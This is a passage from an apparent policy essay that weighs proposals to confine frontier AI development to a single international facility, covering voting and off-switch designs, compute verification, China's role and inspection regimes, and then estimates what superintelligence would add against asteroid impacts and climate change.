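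Forethought worries most that the United States might take over the project. The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, so it could settle most questions alone. Releasing a model's files, deploying a model or changing its basic aims would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so any four founders could block these decisions. The leaders of all nine countries would have switches that could shut down the data centres. If it proves technically possible, each would also hold part of the encrypted model, which would be unusable until six of them agreed to unlock it.

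These plans would affect the arrival of superintelligence very differently. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, make them easier to understand and control, and move on only after proving them safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough, which might never come. Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than otherwise. Forethought expects this to speed up AI development, and accepts that so a developer would have enough of a lead to stop when it needs to. The argument from need depends on confinement delaying superintelligence. MAGIC would delay it, but Forethought's plan would probably bring it sooner. Neither plan would stop people from using special-purpose AI to look for asteroids or forecast the weather.

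### What Europeans mean by a "CERN for AI"

People often call single-facility proposals a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In European politics, however, the phrase usually refers to a research centre meant to strengthen European technology, not one that would confine the whole field. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes bringing leading researchers together and giving them excellent equipment to build trustworthy AI. It presents the project as an answer to Europe's weakness in technology, which Mario Draghi, former head of the European Central Bank, described in a report. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, has called for such a centre. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal for countries that can't match the United States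 or China alone.

These plans wouldn't confine AI research to one facility, because they don't forbid anyone else to do it. The original CERN doesn't forbid anyone to build a particle accelerator either. It has the largest one because nobody else wants to pay for one that size, but several companies are very willing to pay for frontier AI. The plans may be good industrial policy, but they would add a developer to the race. In the invented example above, a sixth developer no safer than the other five would raise the yearly risk from 9.6% to 11.4%. A publicly funded laboratory might well be safer than a company and might find methods that the others adopt, so the plans could raise or lower the risk.

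### Objections to having only one

Whoever controlled the only facility would control the most powerful technology in the world. Belfield accepts this, but points out that only four or five giant companies and their partners could work at the frontier in 2024, so a joint project would reduce the number of projects from about four to perhaps one. That is still a big change, because customers, staff and governments would no longer be able to turn to a competitor if the developer behaved badly.

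Supporters' better reply is that the realistic alternative may be a project belonging to a single government. During the Second World War, the officials behind the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, hid its funding from the Cabinet, the Vice President and Congress. Belfield argues that a project shared by several governments and companies could not be nearly so secretive, since they would all want to know what they were paying for. Forethought adds that each member would insist on safeguards against the others. These are good reasons to prefer an international monopoly to a national one, but much weaker reasons to prefer it to several regulated companies. Forethought lists concentrated power among its main hesitations about the idea. The off-switches would help, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, where American soldiers could disconnect the switches.

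A single facility is also a single point of failure. Ng's estimate of one in ten million for extinction by AI assumed a chance below 1% that the other leading systems would fail to stop a rogue one. If there is only one leading system, that protection disappears and the estimate rises a hundredfold, to one in 100,000. A single facility is therefore preferable if each additional developer is one more chance of disaster, but worrying if AI systems would keep each other in check. As a compromise, Hausenloy and colleagues would allow a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They argue that a variety of approaches would probably speed up safety research, but admit that a network would be harder to secure.

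Both sides can cite the Manhattan Project as evidence about theft. Hausenloy and colleagues use it to show that governments can keep a secret, since the American military hid the project's purpose until the bombs fell, even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with British citizenship who passed the project's secrets to the Soviet Union. Both are right, because the project stayed hidden from the public while the Soviet government learned a great deal about it. This history suggests that a joint facility could keep its models from criminals, and perhaps from journalists, but that a determined government would eventually steal something.

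At present, the leading companies may not be able to keep out the best government hackers. A state-run site could impose security measures that few companies would choose. Belfield describes staff working without their phones in cramped, windowless rooms, after investigators have checked their finances and family ties abroad. He expects such rules to drive some researchers away and slow the work. Even so, one site with that level of protection seems safer than five companies without it. Giving every member country a copy of the finished model would remove much of this advantage, because thieves could then target the country with the weakest security.

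### Countries and models outside the arrangement

China is the hardest case. Belfield thinks a joint project with China is neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of espionage would be too high. He would keep China away from the frontier by denying it advanced chips, and reassure it by sharing some evidence of what the partnership was doing. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two governments to back the world's best AI laboratory together, because they think a race would be dangerous for both, as the nuclear arms race was. Forethought would leave China out of the founding group but encourage it to join later, and would leave Taiwan out too, to make it easier for China to join.

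China would have a strong motive to steal the results or threaten the facility if it were left out, and an opportunity to steal them if it were let in. Belfield thinks a rival government that couldn't win the race would have to submit to American dominance, make an agreement, or threaten to escalate. A plan that excludes China therefore has to make the agreement attractive, and some redacted test results are not much to offer a government that fears for its survival. Forethought's offer is more generous, with cheap access, equity and a promise not to use AI to violate the sovereignty of countries in good standing.

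The plan to hold China back by restricting its access to chips also looks less workable than it did in September 2024, when Belfield wrote his paper. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download, trail the frontier by only about four months. Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, despite American restrictions on chip exports that began in 2022. If those companies kept publishing outside the arrangement, a single facility could pause for about four months before the public had something as good as its best model. Forethought thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable at a critical moment, so a four-month lead is worth having. But it is far too short for a facility like MAGIC, which might pause for years.

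Supporters can reply that people who publish open-weight models have to train them first, which takes a lot of chips, so a worldwide limit on computing would stop both them and OpenAI. Some of these publishers may also keep up partly by learning from the leaders' published models and methods, so the gap would widen once the leaders stopped publishing. Both replies are reasonable, but the first depends on China's agreement, and people would still have the models they had already downloaded.

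### Whether inspectors should come first

Many people who want international control of AI would begin with an inspectorate, usually one like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. An inspectorate doesn't need to own computers or build anything, and it can start before governments have agreed on what to forbid. It also avoids concentrating power in one laboratory.

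Hausenloy and colleagues object that testing finished systems comes too late, because a model may become dangerous during training. Somebody therefore has to watch the training constantly and be able to stop it, which they think is possible only in one central facility. The break-ins of July and September 2026 partly support them, since both happened before the developer had released the model involved. But inspectors could work inside several companies while training is under way, so the objection, though good against an agency that examines only finished products, is weak against inspectors with permanent access.

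Nuclear inspection also has a mixed record. Lawfare examines how the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart dealt with Iran, Syria and Russia, and concludes that plans for an AI agency have to allow for the difficulties those agencies met. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, uses the case of Iran to argue that an AI inspectorate would not be enough to prevent international crises. Inspectors can report what a country is doing, but other governments still have to decide how to respond.

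A single facility has the same limitation, because a ban on outside research needs somebody to find the people breaking it and governments willing to act when they are found. Since the facility would need inspectors, and inspectors would be useful even without it, there is a strong case for starting with them. Belfield himself would start with national regulation, then add an inspection agency and an agreement on chips, and only then set up the joint project. He expects the whole process to take years or decades, as it did for nuclear energy, which may be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away.

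Belfield also compared private, national and allied projects on seven desirable properties. He ranked the allied project first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says they are open to debate. Still, the low ranking for feasibility is significant because it comes from a supporter. Hausenloy and colleagues leave political feasibility out of their paper.

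### Positions in 2026

The best-known supporter inside the industry is Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and has long favoured some kind of CERN for AI. At Davos in January 2026 he said that he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, but that it would be useless for one company, or even the whole West, to act alone. In effect, he agrees with the aim but doubts that anyone can achieve it.

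Later in the year, the discussion shifted from gathering everyone in one place to slowing down. Employees of AI companies called for a slowdown in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working within the companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

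Amodei's proposal leaves several companies at the frontier. Its use of evaluators is much closer to inspection than to isolation, although the evaluators would need the companies' permission to be on site. The other two steps raise the problem that single-facility proposals try to solve, because a company that slows down needs to know that its competitors are slowing down too.

Governments had not gone as far. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force, and Trump said at the signing that he would never "stifle" AI. Four days earlier the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China, along with a regular dialogue on superintelligence.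 Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November. China confirmed the dialogue but called it simply an AI dialogue. A joint facility would need far more trust than this, but an incident channel is a sensible place to begin, because two governments that can't tell each other about an accident are unlikely to let each other's inspectors into their data centres.

### How a government could tell that others were obeying

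If governments agreed to confine frontier AI to one facility, each would need evidence that nobody else was training a forbidden model, and the amount of evidence needed would depend on the limit on training compute. An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training. At that speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that several governments had adopted by 2024 for closer scrutiny, takes about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. A run of 10²⁴ operations, MAGIC's limit, takes about 290 chips over the same period.

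MAGIC, the strictest proposal, would also be much the hardest to enforce. A cluster of 29,000 chips fills a large building and uses as much electricity as a town. Belfield argues that random audits would probably catch anyone who diverted enough chips for a frontier run, and at this scale he is likely to be right. But 290 chips, enough to reach MAGIC's limit, fit in a single room. Once the world had three million chips, inspectors who lost track of one in 10,000 would be missing enough to reach that limit.

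Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the nuclear agency's methods one by one to see how they might apply to AI. For a single facility, a government would need to observe at least four things:

1. *Where the chips are.* A registry would follow each advanced chip from the factory to the data centre, and auditors would visit sites at random to compare the registry with the racks. Inspectors can also send a coded question to a chip and time the reply, because a chip that somebody has moved to another continent takes longer to answer.
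2. *What the chips are doing.* A company may own 50,000 chips quite legally and use them to serve its customers. Belfield describes a method in which inspectors send challenges to random chips, and a late answer suggests that a chip is busy with something else. This shows that a chip is in use but not what for, so inspectors would also need reliable records that distinguish training a model from running one.
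3. *What the facility itself is doing.* Its managers would be in the best position to cheat. Belfield suggests chips that begin a large run only after every member has approved it with its own digital key. Members would also have to test their off-switches from time to time, to make sure that they still worked.
4. *What appears elsewhere.* If a company outside the facility suddenly released a model far better than its declared computing could explain, that would be evidence of a hidden training run. So would reports from its employees, who would need legal protection to come forward.

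The first two observations suggest a test. Inspectors would count the chips they couldn't account for or whose work they couldn't explain, then multiply that number by the chips' speed and the time available. If the result is less than the computation needed for a forbidden training run, nobody can have used those chips to carry one out. If it is more, the government has to trust that nobody did.

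No government could apply this test worldwide in 2026, because no registry covers the world's AI chips. The test would also miss people who improve a model they have already downloaded, which takes far less computing than training a new one.

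## Estimating what superintelligence would add against asteroids

Asteroids are a good first test of the argument from need because astronomers can count them, predict their paths and estimate how often they hit Earth. The argument succeeds here only if an asteroid or comet that people could defend against with a superintelligence, but not with ordinary tools, is reasonably likely to arrive during the delay.

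### How often asteroids strike

A *near-Earth object* is an asteroid or comet whose orbit brings it close to Earth's orbit. Astronomers know of more than 42,000 near-Earth asteroids, according to *From Earth's Harshest Landscapes to Lunar Horizons* (2026). NASA (2023) warns that an object 50 metres across could destroy a city and one 140 metres across could devastate a region. It adds that anything above a kilometre might cause damage worldwide. The asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs was about 10 kilometres across.

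Large asteroid impacts are too rare to count by watching the sky, so astronomers simulate them. In *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context*, Nugent, Andersen and colleagues (2025) simulated five million near-Earth objects with realistic orbits and followed each for 150 years. Three hit the Earth, so the chance that a given object strikes in a given year is about 3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150), or four in a billion.

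They put the number of real objects above 140 metres at 22,800, so one of them should hit about every 11,000 years. That estimate rests on only three hits in the simulation, and one more or fewer would have changed the rate by a third. Two recent studies that they cite imply an interval of about 25,000 years. Applying the simulation's rate per object to NASA's estimate of 230,000 objects above 50 metres gives a strike roughly every 1,100 years. *Planetary Exploration Horizon 2061 Report, Chapter 3* (2022) gives intervals of about a million years for objects of 1 kilometre and a few hundred million years for those of 10 kilometres.

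The table turns these intervals into the chance of a strike during a ten-year delay.

| Size (at least) | Likely damage | Average interval | Share found | Chance in ten years | Chance in ten years from objects nobody has found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | A city | 1,100 years | 8–10% | 1 in 110 | 1 in 120 |
| 140 m | A region | 11,000–25,000 years | About 45% | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,500 |
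| 1 km | Worldwide | About 1 million years | About 95% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | A few hundred million years | Almost certainly all the asteroids, but few of the comets | About 1 in 30 million | Lower still |

An asteroid strike might not kill anyone, since most of the Earth is sea or desert. Nugent and colleagues cite simulations in which objects of up to 200 metres sometimes affect no one, but in which an object of 180 to 200 metres also has a small chance of affecting a million people.

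The argument from need depends on the last column. Once astronomers have found an asteroid and computed its orbit, they can tell whether it will hit Earth in the next hundred years. If it will miss, it poses no danger in that time, and if it will hit, people have time to act. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of December 2025* (2025) lists 873 asteroids above 1 kilometre and estimates that about 50 remain to be found, so the search has removed about 95% of the danger from asteroids of that size. Above 140 metres, astronomers had found 11,343 and expected to find another 14,000.

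Other estimates of the share of middle-sized objects found are lower. Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, said in February 2026 that the agency had located about 40% of those above 140 metres (The Washington Times, 2026). The European Space Agency's *40 000 near-Earth asteroids discovered!* (2025) gives 30% for those between 100 and 300 metres. Astronomers have to estimate how many objects they haven't seen, so some disagreement is normal. According to ESA, none of the asteroids found so far is a cause for concern in the foreseeable future.

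The remaining danger should fall considerably over the next ten to fifteen years. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which opened in 2025, will photograph the southern sky repeatedly for a decade, and *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025) forecasts that it will discover about 127,000 near-Earth objects. NASA plans to launch NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, in 2028, and expects it to raise the share of near-Earth objects above 140 metres that have been found to 90% within 10 to 12 years. The chance of an unexpected impact by an object that size would then be between 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 25,000 per decade. The new telescopes will help less with smaller objects. In simulations of NEO Surveyor's first five years, *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) found that it would detect over 90% of objects a few hundred metres across but only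 a small share of 50-metre objects.

### How to move an asteroid

Suppose that astronomers do find an asteroid on course for the Earth. Preventing the impact takes five steps:

1. *Detect it.* A telescope photographs the same patch of sky several times in one night, and software looks for points of light that move against the stars.
2. *Compute the orbit.* A few nights of observations fit many possible orbits. Later observations rule most of them out, until astronomers can say whether the asteroid will hit, and roughly where.
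3. *Decide.* Governments choose whether to attempt a deflection, who will do it and by what method, or whether to evacuate the area instead.
4. *Launch.* Engineers build a spacecraft, if none is ready, and send it to meet the asteroid, which may take a year or more.
5. *Push.* The spacecraft changes the asteroid's speed slightly, and the change has years to take effect.

The push can be very gentle. If it speeds the asteroid up in its direction of travel, the asteroid moves to a slightly larger orbit, which takes longer to complete. For a roughly circular orbit, a speed increase of one part in a million lengthens each lap by about three parts in a million. The asteroid therefore falls further behind its old schedule on every lap, and after some years it reaches the crossing point too late to meet the Earth. This gives a simple rule:

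displacement ≈ 3 × change in speed × elapsed time

The Earth's radius is 6,371 kilometres, and ten years is about 316 million seconds. Moving the impact point by one Earth radius with ten years to spare therefore requires a change in speed of 6,371,000 ÷ (3 × 316,000,000) metres per second, which is 6.7 millimetres per second, or 24 metres per hour. With one year to spare, the change has to be ten times as large. Planners would want a margin, because a shift of one radius only just turns a direct hit into a miss. Early detection matters so much because each doubling of the warning time halves the push needed.

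### DART and Hera

NASA has tested the last step, deflection, on a harmless asteroid. On 26 September 2022 it flew its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, which is 151 metres across and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. DART had a mass of 580 kilograms, according to TecnoAndroid's *Sonda Hera vola a rettangoli attorno agli asteroidi di DART*, and was travelling at 6.1 kilometres per second. Astronomers measured the effect by timing Dimorphos's orbits. Each orbit had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes before the impact and took about 33 minutes less afterwards, according to ESA's *DART impact might have reshaped Hera's target asteroid* (2024). The impact changed Dimorphos's speed by 2.6 millimetres per second.

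DART alone was too light to do that. The crash also threw rock off the asteroid, and the recoil pushed Dimorphos much as exhaust gas pushes a rocket. Physicists measure this gain with beta, the total momentum the asteroid gains divided by the spacecraft's own momentum, so beta would be 1 if no debris had escaped. The true value is uncertain because nobody has measured Dimorphos's mass. If Dimorphos is 2.4 times as dense as water, its mass is about 4.3 billion kilograms. DART would then have changed its momentum by about 11 million kilogram-metres per second, compared with the spacecraft's own 3.5 million, which makes beta slightly more than 3. The DART team's estimate for the same density is about 3.6, because it allows for the angles involved.

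ESA sent a second spacecraft, Hera, partly to do that. It arrived in November 2026, and ESA released the first images on 25 November. IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026) describes three surprises. DART had flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. It had also left Dimorphos tumbling, although the same side had always faced Didymos before the impact. Hundreds of boulders, most of them a few metres across or smaller, are circling the pair. KSL's *New images reveal stadium-size crater left by humanity's first planetary defense test* adds that the Hera team doesn't yet know whether DART knocked the boulders loose.

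Hera is scheduled to move in to about 13 kilometres in December to measure the mass. In January 2027 it should release two small satellites, one of which will use radar to examine an asteroid's interior. The boulders might hit the satellites.

In 2024 a team led by Sabina Raducan reported about 250 computer simulations of DART's impact, each of which took around a week and a half to run. The simulations suggested that Hera would find no crater, because the impact had probably reshaped the whole asteroid. Hera found a large crater, and boulder fields elsewhere that look just as they did before the impact. A superintelligence might have written better simulations, but it would have had the same shortage of facts about what Dimorphos is made of and how loosely it holds together, and the way to get those facts was to go there. This supports the objection, which Nielsen took seriously, that science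 depends on observation as well as deduction.

DART also shows how much present technology could do. It changed the speed of Dimorphos by 2.6 of the 6.7 millimetres per second needed in the ten-year example, so three such spacecraft could deflect an asteroid of that size, or one could if it hit 26 years before the predicted impact. An asteroid 1 kilometre across has about 290 times the mass of Dimorphos and would take around 750 DARTs in the ten-year example. A bigger rocket could carry a much heavier spacecraft, but somewhere between the size of Dimorphos and 1 kilometre, crashing a spacecraft into the asteroid stops being practical. NASA's plans therefore include studying when only a nuclear explosive would be strong enough.

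Dimorphos's orbit around Didymos was convenient to measure, but a real deflection would have to change an asteroid's orbit around the Sun. DART also did this, very slightly. NASA announced the change in solar orbit in March 2026, according to Engadget's *NASA's DART mission left a stadium-sized crater in an asteroid*.

### The false alarm of 2024 YR4

The first two steps had a real test soon afterwards. On 27 December 2024 ATLAS, a NASA-funded telescope network, discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across, two days after it had passed closest to the Earth. Some of the orbits that fitted the early observations led to an impact on 22 December 2032. The estimated chance of an impact passed 1% on 27 January 2025, and two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations' space office, as Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid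 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) recounts. The chance peaked at 3.1%, the highest that astronomers had ever given for an asteroid of this size, and soon fell to almost zero.

In a false alarm, the estimated chance of impact usually rises and then suddenly falls. We can picture the places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact as a long line across space, with the Earth somewhere on it. If the line is a hundred Earths long, the chance of a hit is about 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 33 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%. If another observation then shortens the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. So the rise in January 2025 didn't mean that anything had gone wrong.

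Astronomers took longer to rule out an impact on the Moon. By June 2025 they put the chance that 2024 YR4 would hit it at 4.3%, and they did not expect to observe the asteroid again until 2028. Andy Rivkin and Julien de Wit then realised that the James Webb Space Telescope might just be able to see it in February 2026. *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon* (Strickland, 2026) reports that they had to develop new techniques to detect an object as faint as an almond at the distance of the Moon. The asteroid will miss the Moon by about 21,000 kilometres. Most recently, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) puts its diameter at about 61 metres and rules out an impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

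Rivkin and de Wit saw an opportunity that others had missed. A superintelligence might have seen it sooner, which is a small point in its favour. But the two researchers also needed Webb, which was the only observatory able to see the asteroid, according to Live Science's *'City killer' asteroid will narrowly miss the moon, James Webb Telescope reveals*.

If 2024 YR4 had been on course for a city, a push in late 2028, four years before impact, would have needed to change its velocity by about 17 millimetres per second. A spacecraft like DART could in theory have changed the velocity of such a light asteroid by about 39 millimetres per second, if it didn't break the asteroid apart. The hard part would have been agreeing on a mission, building the spacecraft and reaching the asteroid within four years of its discovery.

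### Where the limits are

Most of the five steps are short of something other than intelligence.

| Step | Main limit in 2026 | What superintelligence might add |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Telescopes, and money to build and run them | Cheaper designs; a closer search of existing images |
| Compute the orbit | Enough observations, spread over enough time | Cleverer observing plans; little in the calculation itself |
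| Decide | Agreement between governments | Better forecasts of the damage under each option |
| Launch | No spacecraft stands ready; money and building time | Faster design and manufacture |
| Push | Facts about the asteroid's interior; force, if it is large | Better models; new methods of pushing |

Planetary defence is short of money. Congress told NASA to find 90% of objects above 140 metres by 2020, and NASA fell far short. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) says that funding constraints delayed the launch of NEO Surveyor from 2026 to 2028 and raised its expected cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In May 2025, one full-time civil servant oversaw NASA's entire planetary defence office, with help from one contractor. One of the observatories that the auditors contacted had two old cameras that needed replacing,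 which doesn't require superintelligence.

Ground-based telescopes also can't see asteroids that approach from the direction of the Sun. ESA plans to watch that part of the sky with NEOMIR, an infrared space telescope, but it won't launch until the mid-2030s. Because of gaps in coverage, astronomers discovered 2019 OK, which is between 60 and 130 metres across, only on the day it flew past well inside the Moon's orbit, and 2020 LD, which may be larger still, only after it had passed. Even a superintelligence couldn't have computed either asteroid's orbit without observations of it.

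Where thinking does limit detection, special-purpose AI already helps. ATLAS produces many false candidates because dust, satellites and electronic faults can look like moving points of light. Rabeendran and Denneau (2021) trained a neural network to tell these from real asteroids. It recognised 99.6% of real asteroids and cut the number of candidates that astronomers had to check by 90%. Kruk and colleagues (2022) used volunteers and a machine-learning system to search old Hubble Space Telescope images, and found 1,701 asteroid trails, about 1,000 of which matched no known object. Confining frontier AI wouldn't affect either system.

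Of the limits on asteroid defence, the need for political decisions seems the one that more intelligence is least likely to remove. According to ESA's *Risky asteroids*, a United Nations advisory group of space agencies assesses possible missions when an object is larger than 50 metres and has more than a 1% chance of impact. The group can only recommend a course of action, and governments would then face an awkward choice. Pushing an asteroid moves its impact point gradually across the Earth's surface, so a push that is too weak may land it on a country that was never in danger. A superintelligence could calculate the risk to each country very precisely, but that country might still refuse to accept it.

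### The best case for superintelligence

Long-period comets support the argument from need much better than asteroids do. They take more than 200 years to go around the Sun, and some take millions. They spend nearly all that time far beyond the planets, too faint to see, so astronomers can't catalogue them in advance as they can asteroids. They can be several kilometres across and may hit at more than 50 kilometres per second. Astronomers discovered comet Siding Spring in January 2013, and in October 2014 it passed Mars at about a third of the distance between the Earth and the Moon. If it had been heading for the Earth, people would have had 22 months to respond.

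If a spacecraft reached such a comet six months before impact, there would be too little time for the threefold gain from a changed orbit. The comet would have to move sideways by an Earth radius in those six months, at about 0.4 metres per second. DART changed Dimorphos's speed by less than a hundredth of that, and the comet might have hundreds of times Dimorphos's mass. Only one or more nuclear explosions could plausibly deflect it, and no country has such a mission ready. People with ordinary tools might fail in this case, and a technology that let them design, build and launch something enormous within a year could save billions of lives.

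For this to work, the superintelligence would probably have to arrive long before the comet. If it existed only in a data centre when the comet was discovered, it would have just 22 months to get the factories, rockets and fuel it needed. If it had spent the previous decade helping people build industry in space, they might already have what they needed. So delaying superintelligence could matter even if somebody still built it before the comet appeared.

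Better telescopes will help with comets too. In 2021 astronomers announced Bernardinelli–Bernstein, an exceptionally large comet, ten years before its closest approach to the Sun, when it will be about as far out as Saturn. Smaller comets are harder to see at that distance, but the Rubin Observatory should find many of them earlier than older telescopes could.

The main weakness of the case is that such comets rarely hit Earth. Objects larger than 1 kilometre hit about once in a million years, so the chance of an impact during a ten-year delay is about 1 in 100,000. Astronomers generally attribute only a few per cent of impacts to long-period comets. If the share is 5%, the chance of a comet this size hitting during the delay is 1 in 2 million, about the same as for undiscovered asteroids. The combined chance is about one in a million. Even if superintelligence would have stopped every one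 of these objects, it could not reduce the chance of a worldwide disaster during the delay by more than that. The chance of human extinction is lower still, since people would probably survive most such impacts. The philosopher Toby Ord puts it at about one in a million for a whole century.

Smaller objects are much more likely to hit, but superintelligence would add less against them. A 50-metre asteroid, which could destroy a city, might arrive without warning in any decade. With a few weeks' warning, the sensible response would be to evacuate the area, which people already know how to do. A superintelligence wouldn't know about an asteroid that no telescope had detected. It might make telescopes so cheap that governments built hundreds of them, which is probably its most useful contribution against asteroids, but governments could buy much of the same protection now.

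The argument from need is right that a large asteroid will eventually come, and that people, if they are still here, will want to be able to stop it. But this is a reason to acquire that ability within the next hundred thousand years or so, and a ten-year delay makes little difference on that timescale.

### The deflection dilemma

Being better able to deflect asteroids might not make people safer. In *Dangers of Asteroid Deflection* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro pointed out that anyone who can turn an asteroid away from the Earth can also turn one towards it. American weapons scientists had recently proposed using nuclear explosives for deflection. Sagan and Ostro thought that, given the history of the twentieth century, nobody could guarantee that a reckless leader would never control such a system. Large impacts are so rare that even a small yearly chance of misuse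 could be greater than the natural danger.

Near misses make this worse, because they are much more common than hits. NASA counted 176 asteroids that passed closer than the Moon in the year to December 2025, nearly all of them small. Suppose a government can shift asteroids by ten Earth radii. A disc ten times as wide as the Earth has a hundred times the area, so about a hundred asteroids pass through it for each one that hits the Earth. The government couldn't steer all of them onto the Earth, since changing when an asteroid arrives is much easier than changing its path. Even so, it could use many more asteroids as weapons than would hit the Earth naturally.

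Critics of Sagan and Ostro have good replies. A government that can deflect a large asteroid almost certainly has nuclear missiles, which arrive in half an hour instead of years and hit the city they are aimed at. Aiming an asteroid is also far harder than making it miss. To protect the Earth, a spacecraft can push the asteroid anywhere outside a circle about 13,000 kilometres across, but to destroy a particular city it has to bring the asteroid down within a few tens of kilometres of the target. Other countries would also notice, because astronomers around the world track known asteroids and would see one leave its predicted course, perhaps in time to push it back.

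These replies seem decisive for the technology of 2026. A single DART would shift a 1-kilometre asteroid by about 8.5 kilometres over ten years, which is useless as a weapon. The replies are weaker for a system that could stop a comet at six months' notice. That capability makes the best case for superintelligence, but it also makes the deflection dilemma most serious. Such a system could move a large asteroid a long way in a short time, so other countries might have no chance to respond. Accuracy wouldn't matter much to somebody who wanted to threaten everyone at once, because an asteroid several kilometres across would be a catastrophe wherever it landed.

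Joint control, such as requiring several governments to approve each launch, might reduce the danger. But it would take the same kind of trust as a single AI facility, and governments may be slow to give it for similar reasons. Sagan and Ostro advised finding the dangerous objects first and not building powerful deflection systems until there was something to deflect. That is reasonable for asteroids, because once astronomers had found one, they would usually have years of warning before it hit. Waiting is a real risk with comets, but they hit so rarely that the risk is very small in any one decade.

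## Estimating what superintelligence would add against climate change and other environmental damage

Climate change is a better case for the argument from need than asteroids are, because the harm has already begun. A dangerous asteroid will probably not arrive during a ten-year delay, but people will emit carbon dioxide (CO2) in every year of it. Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects 38.2 billion tonnes from fossil fuels in 2026, slightly less than the year before, partly because the Iran conflict reduced oil use. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than the year before. If superintelligence would cut these emissions sharply, delaying it would do real damage.

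### The bets on AI

In October 2024 an interviewer asked Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, whether the world could meet AI's energy demand and still keep to its climate goals. According to ITPro's *We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway*, he replied that the world would miss those goals anyway "because we're not organized to do it", and that he would "rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it". Computing's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt urges AI acceleration, dismisses climate goals* also quotes him saying that "we're not going to get there through conservation".

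Schmidt was defending the electricity use of data centres rather than discussing isolated laboratories, but his bet resembles the argument from need. His reason for pessimism doesn't fit his remedy. If the world misses its goals because it isn't organised, it lacks agreement, and it isn't obvious how a more intelligent machine would supply that. A more charitable reading is that AI would make clean technology so cheap that countries would adopt it without needing an agreement. In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies, which is a reason to check his claim carefully but doesn't make it false.

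Sam Altman predicted in an essay that "nearly-limitless intelligence and abundant energy" would lead to triumphs such as "fixing the climate" and founding a space colony (quoted in Elsayed-Ali, 2025). He also thought that superintelligence might be only a few thousand days away. Demis Hassabis told Wired in June 2025 that AGI could solve what he calls root-node problems, whose solutions make many other problems solvable, and gave new energy sources as an example.

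Climate scientists tend to emphasize deployment, which mostly means building technology that already exists. Pierre Friedlingstein, who led the 2026 carbon budget, said in November that the long-term answer "remains the rapid deployment of clean energy technologies", as quoted in Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026).

### Where the shortages lie

Reducing the harm from climate change takes several kinds of work, and more intelligence would help with some of them much more than others.

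Inventing cheaper clean technology is the part where knowledge is scarcest. People know how to get cheap electricity from the sun and wind, but not how to make cheap clean steel, cement or jet fuel. *Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the intergovernmental International Energy Agency (IEA) that almost half the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations. (At net zero, people remove as much greenhouse gas as they emit.) The IEA had lowered that share to about 35% by 2023. By either estimate, a superintelligence would have plenty to invent, but more than half the cuts would come from technologies already on sale.

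Building takes capital and time. Stern and colleagues put the investment needed at $4 trillion a year or more by 2030. Africa has about 60% of the world's best solar resources but received less than 2% of clean-energy investment in 2023, and Africans need cheaper loans more than they need better solar panels. Equipment is also scarce. Kauf's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026), a presentation for the IEA, shows waits of years for gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new power lines. Even the largest technology companies face these waits, although they have the best AI systems and more money than almost anyone.

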